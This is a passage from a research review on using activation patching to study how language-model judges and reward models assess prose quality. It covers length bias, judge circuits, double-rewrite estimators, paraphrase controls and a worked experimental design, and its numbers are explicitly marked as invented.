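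However, not every reward model favours length. In *reward-lens*, three pairs with the same content at different lengths suggested that Skywork penalises length (effect size −1.13) and that length barely affects ArmoRM's scores (−0.02). Skywork also penalised a confident tone and heavy formatting, ArmoRM rewarded both, and both models penalised flattery, though each of these traits had only two pairs. But adding a "verbosity" direction raised Skywork's reward, which illustrates how much the measured effect of length depends on the test. A repetition test used a single pair, so its effect size was meaningless.

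Longer answers can also be better ones. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six judges tended to give higher scores to longer answers to the same question, with median rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. But the paper's two groups of answer sheets had nearly equal average scores, even though answers in one group were more than twice as long. The longer answers to a given question probably scored well because they covered more of the marking criteria.

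Correcting a reward model for length alone is risky. In a single run in *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a length-only correction raised accuracy on a benchmark's hard items from 42.0% to 72.0% but lowered it on the easy ones from 87.6% to 46.3%. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that suppressing a preference for length can also shift the pressure to other biases, most likely flattery and expressed confidence. For patching, it's simpler to keep the passages' length and formatting equal. The features to count include paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold type, which *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists as possible sources of bias.

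### Summaries with deliberate errors

The closest precedent for patching with degraded passages uses news summaries. Vasava and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, had GPT-4o insert a fixed number of errors into summaries and record which tokens it changed. Four of the eight kinds of error affected readability: wrong prepositions, wrong tenses, misspellings and reordered text. The other four affected accuracy: changed names, changed numbers or dates, wrong pronouns, and antonyms or negations.

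Two models trained as judges, Themis and Prometheus, rated the summaries from 1 to 5. Vasava and Jiang kept only the pairs in which the clean and damaged summaries got different ratings. They then copied states from the run on the clean summary into the run on the damaged one, either at the last token of the prompt or across a six-token window starting at the error. They measured the difference between the logits of two ratings for the last token, and the expected rating for the windows.

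In both judges, MLPs in layers 0 to 5 registered the error at the changed token. Attention blocks in the middle layers (mainly 13 to 15 in Themis) then carried this information to the last token. Later MLPs turned it into a rating, which emerged at about layer 26 in Themis and layer 25 in Prometheus. When Vasava and Jiang switched off individual attention heads in Themis, the heads that mattered were concentrated in layers 10 and 11.

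Attention had an effect at different tokens depending on the type of error. For a wrong preposition, the effect extended over the next two or three tokens, presumably because the model had to check the surrounding grammar. For a changed name or number, it stayed at the changed token. The window effects for readability and accuracy errors also differed in size by about a factor of ten, and changed names, numbers and antonyms produced the strongest. A judge can check those changes against the article, but literary passages usually come without a reference text.

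Vasava and Jiang excluded changes of style, which they call "multi-token, semantically entangled". A cliché or a broken rhythm would therefore have failed their selection criteria. Their method seems usable for single-word replacements in a metaphor, but there's no evidence yet that it could trace the effect of damaging a paragraph.

### Judgement, verdict words and the judge's role

Many of the components that affect a verdict may only help the model produce an answer in the requested format. For example, Gemma-3-12B rated two sentences 3 out of 5 for similarity, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) traced such differences in five models. They used matched prompts and estimated from gradients how patching would change the expected rating. The five tasks were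 grammatical acceptability, logical entailment, sentence similarity, preference between answers, and review sentiment.

For each task they found one circuit for ratings and another for verdict words, and called the overlap the "Latent Evaluator". On the grammar task in Gemma-3-12B, only 3 of the 17 heads they analysed belonged to both circuits. Nine belonged only to the rating circuit and five only to the verdict circuit, so an experiment that used ratings alone would have found 12 heads, three quarters of them specific to that format. Work on prose could check for this with little extra effort by asking for both a rating and a yes-or-no verdict, and keeping the components that appear in both circuits.

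Switching off the shared part severely damaged the models' ratings. In four of the five models, it damaged factual knowledge no more than switching off a random set of the same size, though the damage could still be serious. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on a clinical knowledge test fell from 78% to 48% with the shared part switched off, and to 20% with the random set switched off.

Restoring up to 200 connections recovered nearly all of the rating gap in 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task. Two of the exceptions were Gemma-3-12B on preferences and on review sentiment, where recovery stayed near zero. These are the most subjective of the five tasks, so patching may also have difficulty with prose quality, although it worked well on both tasks in other models. In Gemma-3-12B, the circuits for any two tasks shared about half or more of their components. Huang and colleagues also found a general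 mechanism for raising scores. Together, these results suggest that patching a model's verdict may mostly reveal how the model makes judgments in general.

A model that judges between passages labelled A and B must both choose a passage and attach the right letter to its choice. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) separates these two steps and patches with two kinds of altered prompt, one that changes the correct letter and one that changes the correct content. An experimenter comparing an original passage with its degraded copy could likewise swap their order. A component that still promotes the answer A after the swap is not responding to writing quality.

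Changing only the instructions can also change a model's verdict. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *How role-play shapes relevance judgment in zero-shot LLM rankers*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether a document was relevant to a search query. The clean prompt described the model as a search assistant in favorable terms, such as "capable" and able to rank passages "carefully". The corrupted prompt used unfavorable terms, such as "unreliable" and "wrongly", and the two descriptions had the same number of tokens. The researchers measured the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No", or the reverse when "No" was the expected answer, and averaged the results over ten prompt pairs and 100 queries.

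In the early layers, the role's effect appeared at the words describing the role, and in the later layers it reached the last token. Patching at the query or the document had almost no effect. The two strongest heads, both at the last token, were head 24 in layer 14 (recovery score 0.12) and head 23 in layer 13 (0.09). But ablating even one head could change the rankings considerably, so a low recovery score doesn't prove that a head is unimportant.

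The document stayed the same in every pair, so these heads carry information about the role the model was given, not about what makes a document relevant. In a prose experiment, the judge's instructions should therefore be identical for the original and the degraded copy. Repeating the experiment with a different role would show which candidate heads depend on the instructions.

### Does a judging component affect writing?

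A component identified by its effect on a model's verdict may have no effect on the prose the model writes. A verdict is a single choice at the end of a prompt, whereas style depends on every word. The ablations of literary neurons showed that a component can respond to good prose without helping to produce it. This can't be tested directly in a reward model, which has no output vocabulary and so can't generate text.

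Sentiment rewriting gives a better idea of how to test this. In *How Do LLMs Generate Contrastive Sentiments?*, Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert (2026) gave GPT-2 prompts such as "Positive: This movie is good. Negative: This movie is". The aim was to reverse the sentiment with as little change as possible, and the readout was the logit of "bad" minus the logit of "good". They measured each component's contribution to the readout, then multiplied the information that a chosen head took from one position. They did not patch between clean and corrupted runs.

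Head 5 in layer 7 carried the label "Negative" to the last token and favoured the reversal, as did MLPs in layers 8 and 9. Heads 1 and 4 in layer 10 carried the original word, "good", and worked against the reversal. When the prompt ended in "not", so that "good" became the right answer, most of these contributions changed sign. The two layer 10 heads therefore seem to copy a word, and whether that helps depends on which answer is correct.

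Nguyen and colleagues next had GPT-2 rewrite sentences from film reviews to express the opposite sentiment. Amplifying head 5 in layer 7 raised the share of successful reversals from under 50% to over 90%, while the distance from the original sentence changed by less than 10%. So a head found by comparing two words also affected free writing. However, the head was already part of a writing task, which makes this a smaller step than going from judging a finished passage to writing one.

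An experimenter could test whether the attention heads involved in a language model's judgments of writing also affect what it writes. They would first find heads that restore the model's verdict on a degraded passage when patched with their states from the original. They would then apply the same patch with no question about quality in the prompt, and measure the difference in log-probability between two fixed next sentences, one well written and the other a degraded version of it. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) uses this difference with preferred and dispreferred answers, but patches whole layers between a base model and a version trained on human preferences. If the verdict heads restored 60% of the verdict gap but only 3% of the gap in the next-sentence measure, and random heads restored 2% of the latter, the verdict heads would appear to be specific to judging.

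Tests on fixed sentences only measure which text the model assigns higher probability, so a positive result would need a second test on text the model generates. The experimenter would amplify or ablate the same heads during generation and, for comparison, an equal number of random heads. Readers would then rate the continuations without knowing which heads had been changed. *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (2026) similarly measures the effects of its patches on fixed responses and, for film reviews, on text the patched model generates.

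The test should also run in reverse, starting with heads that improve the model's writing and checking whether they change its verdicts. Even overlap in both directions would not be enough if the shared heads only carry information to the last token. Vasava and Jiang found much the same route in Llama-3-8B, which was not trained as a judge, so judging appears to rely partly on general-purpose mechanisms. Patching the shared heads would therefore also have to leave unrelated tasks, such as completing a factual sentence, largely unaffected.

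## Control rewrites and a worked experimental design

A degraded passage differs from its original in more than quality, because any rewriter, human or machine, also makes unintended changes, such as adding length or tidying punctuation. A patch carries over these changes too. Researchers who test reward models have the same problem, and *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) partly solves it by rewriting the text twice.

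### Rewriting twice

Suppose we want to measure how much positive sentiment raises a reward model's scores for film reviews. Negative reviews may also contain more typos than positive ones, so comparing the two could mix the effects of sentiment and typos. A language model can rewrite each positive review as a negative one about the same film, but it also corrects typos. Reber and colleagues therefore have it rewrite the negative version as a positive one, and compare the rewards for the two rewrites. Neither rewrite has typos, so typos can't explain the difference.

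For $n$ texts that originally have the attribute, the estimate is

$$\hat{\tau} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[R\big(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y_i, 0), 1)\big) - R\big(\text{Re}(y_i, 0)\big)\Big]$$

where $R$ is the reward, $y_i$ is the original text, and $\text{Re}(y, 0)$ and $\text{Re}(y, 1)$ are rewrites that remove and add the attribute. For texts that lack the attribute, the language model first adds it and then removes it. The original's own reward never enters the formula.

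Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average under two assumptions. First, the off-target changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, so the language model has to be as likely to fix typos when it makes a review negative as when it makes one positive. Second, the reward must be a sum, with the off-target features contributing the same amount whether or not the attribute is present. If $a_1$ and $a_0$ are the rest of the reward with and without the attribute, and $t$ is the average contribution of the off-target features after rewriting, the two rewrites differ by

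$$(a_1 + t) - (a_0 + t) = a_1 - a_0$$

The original has a different off-target contribution, $t_{\text{orig}}$, so comparing it with a single rewrite leaves an error of $t_{\text{orig}} - t$.

To test the method, Reber and colleagues chose an attribute that shouldn't matter, whether a review starts with a vowel, and added typos only to reviews that start with one. One of these reviews scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, then rewrote that version to start with a vowel again, and both rewrites scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would put the effect of an opening vowel at −2 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct answer of zero. Across the dataset, the single-rewrite estimate became more biased as the number of typos grew, but the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

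They ran a similar test of length on about 9,000 film reviews, using a sentiment classifier instead of the reward model. Length shouldn't affect this classifier much. As they made long reviews increasingly likely to be positive, a plain comparison of long and short reviews showed a large effect of length. The single-rewrite estimate drifted below zero, while the double-rewrite estimate barely changed.

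The correction also matters for real reward models, where double-rewrite estimates of the effect of length were much smaller than those from plain comparisons. In one printed example, an informal answer about video games that starts without a capital letter scored 0.117. GPT-4o's longer version scored 0.155, but when GPT-4o shortened it again, the score fell only to 0.147. Most of the apparent benefit of length in this example probably came from the polish GPT-4o added.

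Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues used double rewriting in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) to study five features of chatbot answers, including length, jargon and vagueness. Three people also judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Readers are needed to establish whether a version with jargon is worse, because double rewriting can only isolate the effect of jargon on a score.

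### A restored passage is not the original

RATE suits sentiment because a model can make a review positive again about as easily as it made it negative. Literary quality is much harder to restore. If a model replaces "to a shallow bowl" with "as smooth as glass", the text no longer mentions a hollow, and a model given only the new sentence has no evidence that there was one. Asked to improve the sentence, it might write "Rain had polished the step to a dark mirror", which is fancier than the cliché but still leaves out the hollow.

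In a hypothetical example, a judge scores the original 2.0, the degraded copy 0.4 and the restored copy 1.0. Suppose that rewording alone lowers a score by 0.3, so the true effect of quality is 1.3. The single-rewrite comparison, original minus degraded, gives 1.6, which is 0.3 too high. The double-rewrite comparison, restored minus degraded, gives 0.6, which is 0.7 too low, so the correction leaves a larger error than the bias it was meant to remove.

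The first assumption of RATE probably fails too. A model told to make a passage worse will tend to add stock phrases, while one told to make it better will tend to add ornament, so the two rewrites won't have the same off-target changes. Even for sentiment, Reber and colleagues found texts where the attribute made little sense. In a neutral question about folding clothes, "so that they're always the same size" became "annoyingly the same size" after two rewrites.

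A model's habits would also make full restoration unlikely. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal narratives and measured 13 features of style. All three models shifted each feature in the same direction, for example towards longer words and more commas. The average change was 1.11 standard deviations when the models were asked to improve the text, 1.16 when they were asked only to rewrite it, and 0.76 when they were asked to preserve the author's voice. The improved versions were also more predictable to GPT-2 than the originals, and could be matched to them by style only 1 to 14% of the time, depending on the model. These were mostly informal stories, so polished literary prose might change less or in other ways.

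Rewriting a text a second time may take it further from the original wording. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model which keeps paraphrasing its own paraphrases settles into a few recurring versions. Human editing doesn't fully remove a model's style either. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), machine-written text that people had edited was still closer in style to machine text than to writing done without help.

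Better models might narrow the gap. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports expert-level writing from models fine-tuned on an author's complete works, in a study that compared them with 28 expert writers. But such a model would write a new passage in the author's manner, and the experimenter would still need readers to judge whether it was as good as the lost one.

Researchers can easily mistake a model's response to traces of rewriting for a response to a literary property. In *LITERARYBIGFIVE*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 write neutral versions of passages from classic books to look for five separate directions of style, such as ornateness and emotionality. In LLaMA2-7B-Chat, the originals and the neutral versions separated mainly along one direction common to all five, which they call overall expressiveness. That interpretation could be right, but the shared direction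 could also come from GPT-4's habits, since it wrote every neutral version, or from LLaMA2's familiarity with the originals, which are famous. A second set of rewrites, in which GPT-4 is asked to keep the original style, would help separate these explanations.

### Paraphrases as placebos

A simpler control is to reword the original without making it worse. The experimenter then compares the effects of the damaging edit and this neutral paraphrase, much as a drug trial compares a drug with a placebo.

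Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, give good reasons to use control rewrites. When they changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, DeepSeek R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. Paraphrasing a single sentence changed the answer almost as often, 14.1% of the time, so the first figure alone is not good evidence of gender bias. They also re-examined a published study of how two Llama models respond to patients' gender and style of writing. The effect was significantly larger than that of a paraphrase in only 5 of 120 tests.

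The paraphrase has to change as much of the text as the degradation it is compared with, because a light paraphrase would make a heavy degradation look more damaging than it is. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of changed tokens from 5% to 60%, the rate at which a model changed its answer about whether a patient should visit a clinic rose from 5% to 13%.

Repeating the same prompt can't replace a paraphrase as a control. In 14 of 24 comparisons, the edits had effects larger than the random variation between runs, but in 12 of those 14 the effect was no larger than that of a paraphrase. Comparing edits with paraphrases can still detect real effects. Changing a patient's gender and then asking whether the patient was male reversed the answer at least 84 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did.

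*Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains* (2026) uses the same logic in a study of models that answer questions from retrieved documents. It measures the damage from masking the correct answer in a document, then subtracts the damage from masking a different span of the same size.

Yang and colleagues note that a paraphrase may change the meaning slightly, which makes the baseline too large and the test too strict. This problem matters more for literature than for medicine. A good writer usually had reasons for choosing each word, so even a careful paraphrase may lose some quality. Subtracting the paraphrase's effect would then remove part of the response to quality that the experimenter wants to find.

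### The passages and their versions

A workable design could use 60 unpublished passages of about 100 words each, four from each of 15 skilled writers. Using unpublished work mostly avoids the problem that the model may have seen the passages in training. The experimenter would use the 40 passages by ten of the writers to find components and keep the other 20 for testing, so that a component that responds only to one author's habits would fail the test.

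Another skilled writer makes all the versions of a given passage, and several such editors divide the passages among them. Human editors are preferable to models here. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared students' revisions of their own essays with revisions by three language models. The students' changes were smaller and went in varied directions. The models moved the essays in a common direction even when told to make minimal edits, and a shared shift like that wouldn't average out in this experiment.

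Each damaging edit gets its own paraphrase, which changes words at the same positions. For the sentence about the step, the versions could be:

| Version | Text | Positions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Rain had worn the step to a shallow bowl | – |
| Cliché | Rain had worn the step as smooth as glass | 6 to 9 |
| Paraphrase for the cliché | Rain had worn the step down to a basin | 6 to 9 |
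| Scrambled image | Bowl had worn the rain to a shallow step | 1, 5 and 9 |
| Paraphrase for the scrambling | Water had worn the stair to a shallow dish | 1, 5 and 9 |

The editors count tokens with the tokeniser of the model under study, so that the versions match in length and their tokens stay aligned. This rules out cuts and additions, which are among the most common edits in practice. The experimenter also measures surprisal, to check that the cliché lowers it and the scrambled image raises it.

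Readers with literary training then compare the original with each version, without knowing which is which. Pairs are better than longer lists because the writers who worked with Chakrabarty and colleagues found it hard to rank four versions of a paragraph, especially the middle two. With five readers for each pair, the 60 passages need 1,200 judgements. Readers should prefer the original to the damaged versions most of the time, and to the paraphrases only about half the time. If they clearly prefer the original to the paraphrases, the editors should rewrite the paraphrases.

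For the 20 test passages, the editors also make a third kind of damaged version that is not used to choose components. For example, they could replace a character's particular reaction with a conventional one. A component that responds to clichés and scrambled images but not to this held-out kind of damage probably detects something narrower than quality.

### One head, with invented numbers

The readout is the difference between the model's logits for the verdicts "good" and "bad". Each measurement takes one short run and no sampling, so a full sweep is practical. Patching each of 1,188 heads and MLP blocks for 40 passages, with four altered versions each, takes about 190,000 runs.

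Suppose the sweep finds one promising attention head, with the following averages. All the numbers are invented.

| Version | Verdict | Gap from the original | Gap restored by the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0 | – | – |
| Paraphrase | 1.7 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Cliché | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.80 |

Patching the head from the original into the cliché version raises the verdict from 0.4 to 1.2, so its ordinary recovery score is 0.8 / 1.6, or 50%. But the head also restores 0.25 of the 0.3 lost in the paraphrase, which readers considered no worse than the original. It evidently responds to rewording as well as to damage. Subtracting the paraphrase from both parts of the fraction gives a corrected share:

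$$\frac{0.80 - 0.25}{1.6 - 0.3} = \frac{0.55}{1.3} \approx 42\%$$

A head that responded only to rewording might restore 0.3 in both pairs. Its ordinary recovery score in the cliché pair would be 19%, but its corrected share would be zero.

The correction assumes additivity, as RATE does. Rewording has to cause the same drop of 0.3 whether or not the new words are a cliché, and the head's response to rewording has to be 0.25 in both cases. Additivity may well not hold. If a passage that already contains a cliché loses only 0.1 from rewording, the gap due to quality is 1.5, and subtracting 0.3 removes too much.

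Patching from the paraphrase into the cliché version would test this directly. If the effects are additive, the head should restore 0.55 of the 1.3 gap between them. If it restores only 0.2, the subtraction was misleading, and the direct figure of about 15% is more believable. This comparison resembles RATE because both versions have gone through the same editor, but it doesn't require anyone to restore a damaged passage.

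The paraphrase might also be slightly worse than the original in ways that readers missed. If the whole 0.3 gap came from lower quality, there would be nothing to subtract and the ordinary score of 50% would be right. If only part of it did, and the head responded to both parts in proportion to their size, the correct score would lie between 42% and 50%. The correction makes little difference for this head. It would matter much more for a head that restored 0.3 in the cliché pair and 0.25 in the paraphrase pair, whose score would fall from 19% to 4%.

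The experimenter should average the restored amounts and the gaps across passages before dividing, because passages with gaps near zero would otherwise produce extreme shares. Subtracting one restored amount from another also adds noise. If each has a standard error of 0.10 and the errors are independent, their difference of 0.55 has a standard error of 0.14.

A corrected share of 42% would be remarkable for one head, since the strongest head in the role-play experiment described earlier restored only 12% of the gap. A real result would more likely involve a group of heads, each with a small effect, and the paraphrase correction would then matter more.

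### Random heads and other donors

Even a corrected share of 42% needs a comparison. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) requires its patches to outperform two controls. One patches the same number of randomly chosen heads from outside the circuit, and the other patches the circuit's heads with states from a prompt that follows the same rule but contains different tokens.

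The first control for the prose experiment could compare the candidate with 100 random heads from the same layers. The comparison has to use the 20 test passages because the candidate was chosen as the best of more than a thousand components in the first sweep. Even if all those components were useless, the best one would beat most random ones on the data used to select it. If the random heads have corrected shares between −3% and 5% on the test passages and the candidate still has 38%, luck is a poor explanation for the candidate's result.

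The second control needs more thought, because a signal of quality should work in more than one passage. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) patched in states from the matching item and, as a control, from randomly chosen other items. In every model, the matching item restored more than any of the 50 controls. That result is desirable for a component that carries a particular word's meaning. For quality, it would be a bad sign if only the passage's own original worked, because the head might then be carrying the passage's content.

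A better set of donors would include a good passage by another writer, the cliché version of that passage, and a second cliché version of the passage under test. The experimenter would patch at the tokens of the question, which are the same in every run. If the head carries a general judgement of quality, the good passage should raise the verdict much more than either cliché version does.

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, shows why the bad donors are necessary. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one head seemed to matter for adding and subtracting clock times. Ablating a group of heads that included it damaged the answers, and restoring the head's own states repaired 82% of the damage it caused. When Quirke moved the head's state from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209. A state from another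 subtraction prompt raised it more, by 1.338, so the head was apparently carrying general information about the prompt and nothing specific to addition.

### Testing the head on new writing

The last test, proposed earlier for heads that affect a verdict, is whether amplifying the head improves the model's writing. The experimenter could multiply the head's output by 1.5 and have the model continue new openings, so that it can't reuse words from an original passage. Readers would compare each continuation with one from the unmodified model. As a control, they would make the same comparison with a random head from the same layer amplified instead.

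Suppose readers prefer the continuation from the candidate head 56% of the time and the one from the random head 51% of the time. With 200 comparisons for each head, the five-point difference has a standard error of five points, so it could easily be due to chance. About 800 comparisons for each would reduce the standard error to 2.5 points, if the judgements are independent. If the preference stays near 50% with that many comparisons, the head's effect on the quality of the model's writing must be small, even if the head has a large effect on the verdict.
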